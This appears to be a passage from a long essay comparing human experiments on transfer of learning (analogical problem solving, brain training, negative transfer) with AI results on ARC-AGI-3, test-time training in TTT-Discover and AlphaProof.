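In that 2025 exchange, Benson-Tilsen said that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the day after training on 300 times less data. He warned against judging such matters by benchmarks, because their tasks tend to be short and similar to one another, with a clear measure of success. Newer tests such as ARC-AGI-3, which puts AI systems into unfamiliar games without instructions, partly address that complaint.

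Later results showed that the models' trouble with new proofs, which Demski had seen persist from one version to the next, was not a fixed limit. In March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. In a statement that Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, Knuth calls this an advance in "creative problem solving" and says he will have to revise his opinions about generative AI. By August, according to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, AI had helped to solve three problems from well-known lists that mathematicians drew up years earlier. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which turned out to be false in three or more dimensions.

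Benson-Tilsen's prediction about concepts is harder to assess from a list of solved problems alone, because a proof can settle a famous question using only familiar concepts, or it can introduce a new one that proves more valuable than the theorem. In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author wrote that AI models had not yet developed "conceptually new theories or structures", though both expected that they would, probably sooner rather than later.

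## Experiments on what people carry from one problem to another

Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen argued largely from examples of how people think. For more than a century, psychologists have run controlled experiments on whether people reuse what they learn, usually by teaching them one task and then measuring how well they do on another.

### Shared elements

Around 1900, many teachers believed that studying a hard subject strengthens the mind as exercise strengthens a muscle, and that learning Latin would therefore help a child reason about anything. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this idea on a small scale. Five people practised marking every word that contained both an e and an s on a printed page, until they had improved considerably. Before and after the practice, they also marked words with other pairs of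 letters, misspelled words and capital As. They improved less on these tasks than on the one they had practised, although the tasks were very similar.

Another person spent about 250 minutes marking verbs. The time needed fell by 30%, and errors dropped from 22 to 11. When the same person marked other parts of speech, the time fell by only about 4%, and errors rose from 15 to 50. Small gains in speed may not come from the training. Eight people who took three of the letter tests twice, with no practice in between, were 5 to 14% faster the second time, though they also missed more.

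Thorndike and Woodworth also had people estimate the areas of rectangles and told them the right answer after each guess. Their estimates of other shapes improved too, but usually not as much. The psychologists concluded that practice probably spreads only where two tasks share identical elements, and described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations". But a shared element can be fairly general. Someone who learns that she underestimates rectangles can correct for this with triangles too, and one participant seems to have done so.

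These were rough experiments with few people and pages of unequal difficulty. They also measured only how well people did on the second task. Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged that practice might help people learn a related task faster without making them any better at it when they start.

### The fortress and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a problem that takes more thought than marking words. The psychologist Karl Duncker had devised it. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Strong rays would destroy it, but they would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. Weak rays harm neither. The doctor must find a way to destroy the tumour with rays and spare the tissue. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

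Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general divides his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them all arrive at the same time.

Of the 50 students who read no story, 8% thought of using several rays. Of the 47 who read about the fortress and knew that the story might help, 76% did. Another 45 read about a general who divides his army in the same way, but to put on a parade that the whole country can see, and 49% of them found the solution. The same solution helped students less when the story used it to solve a different kind of problem.

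In another experiment, students who had found a solution themselves often failed to reuse it. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to work out how to capture the fortress, and 22 thought of dividing the army. They then gave the students the tumour problem and suggested using the first problem as a guide. Only nine of the 22 (41%) came up with the converging rays, compared with 76% of students who had read the answer to the first problem. Those who worked it out had usually written down several other ideas as well, so they may not have known which one to carry over.

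### Having a solution and noticing that it applies

All these students knew that the first problem might help with the second. Outside a laboratory, people usually have to notice this for themselves. Gick and Holyoak therefore asked 27 students to memorise three stories, including the one about the fortress, for what seemed to be a memory experiment. The students then tried the tumour problem. Twelve were told that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them solved the problem. Three of the 15 who got no hint solved it, and Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of those three had used the fortress story.

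The two groups remembered the story equally well, so most of the students without a hint had a usable solution in memory but didn't think to use it. The hint didn't specify which story was relevant. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* later replicated the benefit of a hint. Starting on the tumour problem before reading the story didn't make students any more likely to notice the connection.

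A general intelligence that relies on stored methods needs a way to find the right one. In the "big switch" theory, a mechanism does this by selecting among methods, and for most of these students that mechanism failed.

People are much more likely to reuse a solution when the two problems look alike. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, asked students how to repair the filament inside an expensive light bulb. The solution is to aim lasers through the glass from many angles, so that no single beam is strong enough to break it. Of 21 students whose psychology textbook described the tumour problem and its solution, and who had discussed it in class three to seven days earlier, 81% solved the light bulb problem without any hint, compared with one of ten students who had used other textbooks.

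Lasers resemble X-rays much more than soldiers do. Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature of a new problem activates memories that share it, and that a memory comes to mind once its total activation is high enough. If so, people can easily miss a useful method because they learned it in a situation that looked different.

### What comparing examples adds

People are more likely to notice that an earlier solution applies to a new problem if they have compared several examples. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, gave some students a second story, in which a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw their buckets of water at once. These students wrote down how the two stories were alike, and even before receiving a hint, they were more likely to solve the tumour problem than students who had read only one such story. Gick and Holyoak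 proposed that comparing the stories gave students a schema, an outline of a type of problem without the details of any one case. Here the schema might be that when a large force can't safely take one route, several small forces can converge from different directions.

Comparing two stories seems to help more than just reading both. *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) found that 47% of students who compared two stories solved the tumour problem without a hint, but only 16% of those who read and summarised the same stories without comparing them. After a hint, the totals rose to 68% and 74%. Each group had only 19 students, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that comparing the stories helped students notice the connection to the problem rather than apply the solution.

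The benefit was also easily lost. In the next experiment, students spent half an hour on a questionnaire for an unrelated study before they saw the tumour problem. Only 11% of those who had compared two stories solved it without a hint, about as many as would be expected if they had read no story.

Catrambone and Holyoak eventually found a way to make the effect last. They gave 23 students three examples and asked detailed questions about the goals, obstacles and methods in each. They also reworded the tumour problem to mention that the rays must reach the tumour "all at once". A week later and after another unrelated task, 74% of the students solved the problem without a hint.

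So people can learn a method for a whole type of problem and use it a week later on a different subject. But the experimenters gave them a lot of help, like the teacher in Solomonoff's training sequences. They picked examples with the same structure and asked questions that drew attention to it.

### How far is far?

*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* notes that some researchers think transfer is very hard to find, while others think it is everywhere. Barnett and Ceci (2002) argue in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* that the two sides have been comparing different things, and they classify studies along nine dimensions.

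Three of these dimensions describe what a person carries over:

- the kind of skill, from a fixed procedure to a broad principle
- the kind of improvement, such as greater speed or a better approach
- the demands on memory, which are lower if someone tells the person what to use

The other six describe how the new situation differs from the old one. It may involve another subject, place, time or purpose. The person may work alone instead of with others, or do something by hand after learning it from a book.

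The fortress and tumour problems are about very different topics, but students usually saw both in the same room, within the same hour, as parts of one experiment. When Catrambone and Holyoak made the second problem look like part of a different experiment, the success rate fell sharply, although the topics were no further apart than before. Waiting a week instead of half an hour lowered it only slightly more. This suggests the change of context mattered more than the delay.

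Barnett and Ceci find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but researchers have not yet tested other important conditions. They therefore think it is misguided to estimate a single average effect for far transfer.

### Chess, music and memory training

In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, the psychologists Sala and Gobet (2017) nevertheless averaged the results of experiments on programmes meant to improve children's thinking in general. Chess lessons raised scores on tests of school subjects and mental ability by 0.34 standard deviations, which would move a typical child ahead of about 63% of her classmates. Music lessons raised scores by 0.16 standard deviations, and exercises in working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, raised them by 0.12.

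However, many of these experiments compared the trained children with children who did nothing special. Trained children may do better because the activity is new and exciting or because they expect it to help. A fairer test uses an active control group, which does some other activity instead. The effect of music lessons was 0.25 with ordinary control groups but only 0.03 with active ones. For working-memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one chess study had an active control group, and it found an effect of 0.10. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* later reported two experiments in which children who learned chess did not do significantly better at mathematics than children who learned checkers or Go.

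Near transfer was much more robust. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations with either type of control group.

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, extended the analysis to video games, exercise games and older people, with 21,968 participants. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations. It fell to zero when they used only studies with active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

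Other researchers dispute this. Au and colleagues found that the type of control group makes no meaningful difference, and *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* also cites evidence for that view. Gobet and Sala reply that Au and colleagues mixed near transfer with far transfer and counted some studies more than once. The point about mixing is convincing, because the type of control group made almost no difference to near transfer in Sala and Gobet's results. Including many near-transfer results could therefore hide the difference in far transfer.

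In 2019, a group of 48 researchers objected, much as Barnett and Ceci had, that the programmes are all different and can't be judged together. Gobet and Sala answer that they checked for such differences. In studies with active control groups, their averages for ten combinations of programme and age group ranged only from −0.03 to 0.02, and chance could explain all of that variation.

The average effect of zero for brain training is strong evidence against programmes that try to strengthen abilities such as memory or attention in general. But it is compatible with the transfer that Catrambone and Holyoak found, because they taught people a principle and then tested whether they could use it in another subject, which these programmes don't do.

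Recent studies mostly agree with Gobet and Sala. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (2025) concludes that computerised brain training has limited benefits for healthy older people. *Executive Function and Transfer Effect Training in Children* (2025) tested training several executive functions together, such as switching between tasks and resisting distraction, and found no greater far transfer. For older people with mild cognitive impairment, *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (2026) estimates that the benefits were close to zero 12 weeks or more after training. That estimate rests on only four or five trials, all with some risk of bias, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

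There is at least one apparent exception. In *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* (2026), older adults who trained several executive functions became better than a comparison group at remembering to do things later, such as picking up pens at the shops. The paper suggests that this requires holding an intention in mind and switching between tasks, both among the skills they had practised. If that is right, the result fits Thorndike and Woodworth's idea of shared elements.

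### When an old method gets in the way

Although the fortress story helped, students who read it suggested fewer other ways to treat the tumour, an average of 1.2 compared with 2.1 among students who read no story. Only 2% of them thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of those who read no story. Some readers of the story may have stopped looking because they already had a good answer.

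In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a clearer demonstration of negative transfer. He asked people to measure out an amount of water using jars of fixed sizes. In one problem, they had to get 100 units using jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the second jar, pour from it into the first jar once, which leaves 106 units, and then into the third jar twice. Several more problems could be solved with the same steps.

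Participants then had to measure 20 units using jars of 23, 49 and 3. The familiar method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 is much easier. Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while people who hadn't practised it usually saw the short one. Luchins told some participants to write "Don't be blind" on their papers before these problems, which helped some of them but not all.

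Repeating the long method did little harm here, because it still gave the right answer. It may even be sensible to stick with a method that has worked five times in a row instead of taking time to look for a shortcut. Luchins also included a problem that the long method could not solve, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The long method gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives 25. Many people who had practised the long method failed to solve this problem.

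Experts have this trouble too. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was a well-known sequence of five moves, and the other was less familiar but took only three. Players who had found the familiar sequence said they were looking for a better one, but an eye tracker showed they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the sequence they already had. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar sequence no longer worked, comparable players found the shorter one.

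In related experiments, the same researchers estimated that a familiar solution could make experts perform like players three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were the least affected. Knowing a standard method can therefore keep people from finding a better one, though much greater knowledge seems to offer some protection.

### Teaching general heuristics

The mathematician George Pólya thought people could learn to solve unfamiliar problems better. In his 1945 book *How to Solve It*, he advised readers to understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out and then look back at what they had done. He offered many heuristics for making the plan, such as drawing a figure, trying a simpler version of the problem or recalling a related one.

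This is sound advice, but it can be hard to follow. Gick and Holyoak's students had a related problem in memory and didn't think of it.

Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who became an education researcher, tested whether students could learn to use such heuristics. In an experiment he published in 1979, seven university students worked through the same practice problems and saw the same solutions. He told four of them which heuristic each solution used and reminded them of the heuristics during the final test. Those four improved more than the other three. However, seven students is a very small sample, and the reminders may have worked like Gick and Holyoak's hint.

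Schoenfeld came to think that each of Pólya's heuristics is a name for a whole family of narrower techniques, such as the different ways to "try special cases". To find the sum of the first n odd numbers, a student can calculate the first few sums, get 1, 4, 9 and 16, and guess that the answer is n². If the problem is about the roots of a polynomial, she should instead try polynomials that are easy to factorise. She can know one of these techniques without knowing how to carry out the other. He concluded that students need to learn the narrower techniques and when to use each one.

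Schoenfeld also found that students managed their time badly. When he filmed them working on unfamiliar problems, about 60% of their attempts followed the same pattern. They read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck with it until time ran out, even if they were making no progress. In his courses, he went from group to group asking students what exactly they were doing, why they were doing it and how it would help. By the end of a course, fewer than 20% of attempts followed that pattern.

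Those three questions are a simple meta-level method that applies to any problem. Schoenfeld's results suggest that students can learn to ask such questions and use them on new problems in mathematics. But his students had a skilled and enthusiastic teacher, and his studies didn't test whether they also planned better in chemistry or history. Sala and Gobet recommend that schools concentrate on the material of each subject instead of teaching general problem-solving skills. Their recommendation goes too far if it excludes teaching like Schoenfeld's, which combined general questions with a great deal of mathematics.

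### Years of practice

Most of these experiments gave people an hour or so with an unfamiliar problem, so we can't learn much from them about what someone carries over after many years in a field. Long practice can produce very narrow skills. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a student who practised remembering strings of digits for more than a year and went from about seven digits to more than 70. He had learned to group digits into chunks that meant something to him, but his memory for letters remained ordinary. Chess masters similarly rely on tens of thousands of familiar arrangements of pieces.

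But experience also changes how people see a problem. In a 1982 study, Schoenfeld and Douglas Herrmann asked students and professors to sort mathematics problems into groups. The students tended to group problems about similar objects, while the professors grouped problems with similar solutions. After a month-long course in problem solving, the students sorted more like the professors. Someone who sees problems as the professors did should rely less on surface resemblance to find a method that fits.

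It is hard to test how much long experience in one field helps in an entirely different one, because researchers can't assign people at random to twenty years of chess or engineering. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of mental ability, but this may be because people who are good at such tests are more likely to take up chess and keep playing.

Most experiments also stop after the first attempt at a new problem, so they can miss the faster learning that Thorndike and Woodworth thought possible. In an example that John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz discussed in 1999, ten-year-olds and university students had to plan how to save bald eagles from extinction, and neither group produced a good plan. But when the researchers asked what they would want to find out, the children wanted to know how big eagles are and what they eat, while the students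 asked what kind of ecosystem eagles need. The students had a better idea of where to start looking for a solution, but they were also older, so one can't attribute the difference to their education alone.

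## Tests of AI on unfamiliar problems

Scoring only the eagle plans would have missed that the university students asked better questions. François Chollet makes a similar complaint about tests of AI. A program may play a game very well because its designers built in a lot of knowledge about it, or because it has practised for millions of rounds. Its skill is then little evidence of how it would cope with a different game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. By this measure, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks not known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

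This measure doesn't favour new solutions over reused ones. A system could learn an unfamiliar game quickly by inventing a strategy or by seeing how an old one applies.

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to another grid. Each puzzle is unique, so memorising answers doesn't help. But a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, intentionally or not. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the test's number code for colours, although the prompt never mentioned it.

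The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, which uses 135 small video games instead of puzzles. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

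The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions joined together. This is a rough, practical test similar to Mahmud's measure of how related two tasks are. A finished solution to one game should therefore be of little use in another, but a player can still explore and plan the same way in every game.

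An AI's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who were also new to the game. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI scores 25%. If the AI needed 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so time spent thinking between moves doesn't affect the score.

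*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve every game, meaning only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100%

At first, the best AI models could hardly play. The highest score in March was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two slightly later models, which did no better. Both often identified what a key did, such as rotating an object, but not how that was useful.

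Many of their other mistakes were negative transfer, like that of Luchins's participants with the water jars. The models repeatedly mistook the new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted actions on moves that made sense only in those games. They also carried false assumptions from one level to the next. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 actions despite wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport its character. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

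Scores rose quickly from July, but they depended heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and what it keeps between moves. The foundation's standard harness is deliberately simple and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Since September, the foundation has also reported scores with a "Provider Adapter", which uses the memory features the developer designed for the model. The table shows each model's best score on games that the foundation keeps private.

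| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores by harness are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists scores above 97% for Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4. So within eight months of the test's launch, three companies had models that could learn almost all of these games.

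With the Provider Adapter and the maximum reasoning effort, Astra beat the typical successful person on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. The foundation had expected even an AI that solved the games to need much more exploration than a person. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game across 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 a game plus $5 for each one they finished.

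Chollet's definition also requires the two players to start with similar knowledge, which is harder to arrange. The foundation tried to build games in which the only useful prior knowledge is basic, such as knowing that objects persist and can collide. OpenAI may still have trained Astra on many games of this kind, since the public examples had been available for months. The private games use mostly different mechanics, so this training wouldn't have given Astra the solutions, but it could have taught Astra good habits for exploring.

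### Notations and solvers made for one game

Astra carried forward unusually compact notes. In a game with coloured mechanisms that change length and rotate, it numbered each mechanism and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Other entries recorded where to click for each operation. In another game, it kept track of the turn, its position, which way it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize describes the notes as an algebraic shorthand that Astra made up as it played.

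Other models had already written notes like Astra's, though less precisely, and programmers and chess players have long used shorthand. But Astra's symbols stood for things in one particular game, and it had to play the game to learn how those things behaved.

The foundation also tested Astra in a more elaborate harness, from *PRO-LONG* (2026), which lets a model run its own code and search a log of everything that has happened. In this harness, Astra wrote a set of programs for each game. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra began with maze_solver.py for navigation, then added combat_solver.py for the rules of fighting and patrol_solver.py to model the moving patrols. Another program, sync_state.py, compared Astra's predictions with what happened on the screen to detect errors in its picture of the game.

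Some of this work was probably routine, since programmers have had standard methods for finding a path through a maze, such as A*, for decades. The rules for guards and patrols, however, were specific to tu93. In game after game, Astra wrote a program to read the board, a model of the rules, a search routine and a planner. It seems to have reused a general approach, including general-purpose search, and filled in the details each time.

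This is close to what Wentworth expected, because a search process is of little use in a new game until the player has learned how the game works. It fits Shah's view less well, since Astra could hardly have learned heuristics for tu93 in advance. But Astra may have learned to build such solvers during training, and nobody has measured how much that contributed to its success.

### What keeping earlier reasoning changed

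At the same "high" reasoning-effort setting and on the same games, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The adapter let Astra keep its private reasoning from earlier moves. It also summarised long conversations, a process called compaction.

OpenAI had described the effect of these two settings in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to interpret the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a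 sixth as much text.

The standard harness discarded the models' reasoning after each move, whereas Wang's own system keeps its conclusions. Models in the standard harness therefore had to treat each move as something like a new problem, which is a crude version of case-by-case solving. Both comparisons suggest that a model learns an unfamiliar game much better if it can build on what it has already worked out. This counts as transferring methods between problems if each level is a separate problem, but not if the whole game is one problem, because the model is then remembering its earlier work on that problem. The comparisons don't measure transfer from one game to another.

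These scores also don't isolate the effect of keeping the reasoning, because compaction changed at the same time. With Astra's reasoning effort set to "none", the score still rose from 35.2% with the standard harness to 96.7%. If that setting switches off private reasoning, as its name suggests, there would have been little of it to keep, so most of the gain must have come from something else. Oddly, Astra scored lower on the standard harness with low effort (17.5%) than with none, so small differences in these figures may mean little.

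The two companies' models may not have been tested under equal conditions in July either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether the foundation used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's offered. The foundation replied that it uses one standard setup to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI's 38.3% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, because OpenAI tested its model on the easier public games.

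### Training on a single problem

Astra could keep notes, reasoning and programs while it played, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same. Test-time training changes the weights as well. Researchers had already used it on the ARC puzzles, training the model on altered copies of a puzzle's examples before it solved that puzzle. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* reports up to six times higher accuracy on ARC puzzles.

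In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to open problems in mathematics and engineering. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains an ordinary language model by reinforcement learning on only one problem. The goal is to produce one solution better than any that people know, so the model doesn't have to become good at anything else, or even at this problem on average.

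Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so it is poorly suited to finding the single best solution. Suppose one way of generating solutions always scores 5, while a riskier one scores 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training favours the first, because the averages are 5 and 1. But someone who can try thousands of times and keep the best result should choose the second.

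TTT-Discover therefore maximises the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the reward and β is a positive number. The exponential makes high rewards count for much more than low ones. With β = 1, the safe method still scores 5, but the risky one scores log(0.9 + 0.1 × e¹⁰), or about 7.7. A larger β puts more weight on the best attempts. Training becomes unstable if β is too large early on, and if it is too small later, further improvements, which tend to be tiny, have little effect on the model. The program therefore adjusts β during training so that no single step changes the model too much.

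The method also reuses earlier attempts. It stores every solution and chooses some of them as starting points for new ones, by giving each stored solution s the score

Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best reward achieved by anything built on s, or the reward of s itself if the program hasn't built on it yet. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the store. T is the number of times the program has built on any solution, n(s) is the number of times it has built on s or its descendants, and c sets how much the program explores. If building on a solution repeatedly fails to produce better results, the program gradually shifts to solutions it has tried less often.

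A standard run has 50 rounds. In each round, the model makes 512 attempts and then updates its weights, for a total of 25,600 attempts. A run with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, costs about $500.

### What TTT-Discover found

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed one of the problems in 1955. A solver divides the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups, subtracts every number in the second group from every number in the first, and counts how often each difference occurs. The aim is to make the most common difference occur as rarely as possible. For large n, the count for that difference can't fall below some fraction of n, but nobody knows the exact fraction. Finding a good way to divide the numbers proves that the fraction is no higher than a certain value.

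The best value that people had found was 0.380927. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves solutions with a model whose weights stay fixed, lowered it to 0.380924. TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876, a further drop 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. But when Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked TTT-Discover's model for 25,600 solutions without training it further or reusing earlier solutions, the best was 0.380906. More than a third of TTT-Discover's gain over AlphaEvolve thus required neither training nor reuse.

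TTT-Discover also set a record on another problem, about how evenly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. The 25,600 separate attempts did worse on this problem than the best human result. On a related problem, where higher scores are better, TTT-Discover scored 0.959, slightly below AlphaEvolve's 0.961.

The clearest evidence of what training and reuse each contribute comes from writing fast code for graphics chips. The task was to speed up an operation that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, uses heavily. Yuksekgonul and colleagues switched off parts of their method and recorded the fastest program from each run, in millionths of a second:

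| Method | Fastest program |
|---|---|
| Neither training nor reuse | 5,352 |
| Training without reuse | 5,274 |
| Reuse without training | 2,061 |
| Reuse with ordinary training on the average reward | 1,986 |
| Reuse with TTT-Discover's training | 1,203 |
| Best human program | 1,371 |

Training hardly helped when each attempt had to start from scratch. Building on earlier attempts cut the time by more than half, even with fixed weights. Adding TTT-Discover's training then cut it by another 42%, while ordinary training added very little. The table covers only one task, and more tuning might improve each setting, but it shows how much a search for a new solution can depend on reusing unfinished ones.

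The solutions also contained familiar parts. The competition's organisers, who reviewed the graphics code, called its strategy "similar to the current best human solutions, but executed on better". On the first overlap problem, the model began with one standard optimisation technique, then switched to another that an earlier paper had used. It then found that it could ignore most of the constraints and concentrate on those closest to being violated, which produced the record.

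TTT-Discover needs problems where one failed attempt can be better than another. If the only feedback is pass or fail, the model learns nothing until it has already solved the problem. In *Test-Time Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues partly solved this for programming problems that produce feedback such as error messages. The model uses the feedback on a failed attempt to work out what it should have written, then trains on that. With a third as many attempts, it was as likely to find a solution as a model that kept trying without training.

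### AlphaProof's easier versions

Mathematical proofs present the same difficulty, since a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AlphaProof gets around the difficulty by first training on about 80 million other problems to become a good general prover.

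When this generalist can't solve a problem even after a long search, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variations on it. Some are simpler or more general, some are possible intermediate steps, and others are analogous problems. Pólya advised his readers to try much the same kinds of problems. A copy of the generalist then trains on the variations and the original problem until it proves the original. It gets useful feedback long before that, because it can prove some of the easier variations. AlphaProof builds its own training sequence this way. Solomonoff left that task to a teacher, and Schmidhuber's OOPS could not do it.

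At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems this way, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, and a separate system solved the geometry problem.

On a collection of past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with an ordinary search that used 12 hours of processor time per problem. With training on variations of the problems, it solved 53.9% using 50 days of processor time per problem, and 58.3% using 500 days. Because the training used at least a hundred times as much computation, these figures don't show how much better it is than a search given the same amount of computation. The benchmark runs also pooled the variations of many problems, so practice on one problem's variations may have helped with another. If so, the training was not entirely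 specific to each problem.

Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems all draw on a fixed set of mathematical concepts, while research also requires new ones. They leave open whether practising on variations would help with developing new concepts.

### Does success reveal the method?

Cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) that tests like these can't show what kind of method a system used, because a general method and one that works only on that test can produce the same score. For the ARC puzzles, he imagines people drawing up all the grid patterns likely to appear and labeling each with its rule. A model that learned these labels might do well, but people would have done the reasoning.

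He also uses the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. A program could try every arrangement and correctly conclude that they can't, but it would have to start again for a larger board. Someone who notices that each domino covers one black and one white square, and that both missing squares are the same colour, reaches the same answer and can reuse that reasoning for larger boards.

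In the ARC-AGI-3 replays, Opus 4.7 won a level with a false theory of what clicking did, which confirms that Roitblat's worry is real. But the foundation found the error by comparing the model's stated reasoning with its moves, which partly answers the worry. The mistake then became clear on the next level, so a test with several levels makes it harder to succeed for the wrong reason.

Astra's programs are better evidence than its notes. A model can write a sensible explanation that doesn't match how it chose its actions, but anyone can read patrol_solver.py, run it, check whether its predictions hold in a new level, and try it in a different game. The files still don't show how Astra came to write them, or whether it had seen something similar in training. We know least about Astra's method in its best runs, which scored 99.9%, because the foundation couldn't see the private reasoning that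 the adapter preserved.

Roitblat also objects that people choose the problem, decide how to represent it and define success, and then give the model credit for the last step. He calls this "anthropogenic debt". Harnesses can hide this kind of help. A harness designed by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one ARC-AGI-3 game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. The researchers' strategy suited only the first game. Astra had less help, because it had to discover each game's rules and goal, although people had already reduced the world to a grid and a handful of actions. TTT-Discover had more, since people chose each problem, wrote the function that scored the solutions and sometimes supplied a good program to start from.

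But Roitblat also claims that current models can't switch to a different approach unless someone has built both approaches into them. TTT-Discover changed its approach twice on the overlap problem, without anyone intervening during the run. He predicted that models would not solve insight problems whose answers nobody knew, but the open mathematical problems that AI helped solve in 2026 are strong evidence against this.

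### Whether the solutions are one-off

TTT-Discover and AlphaProof both use general methods to work out a solution to each problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover with nearly the same settings for number theory, graphics chips and single-cell analysis, and AlphaProof makes variations of a problem the same way in algebra as in number theory. Astra's approach to the games also looks general, but the evidence comes from what it wrote, because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its training.

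They often produce solutions that are specific to one problem. The function that improved Erdős's bound proves only that bound, and Astra's patrol solver is useful only where patrols move as they do in tu93. But people can run the graphics code as often as they like. TTT-Discover timed the code on only one type of chip during training, yet it was faster than the best human programs on that chip and three others.

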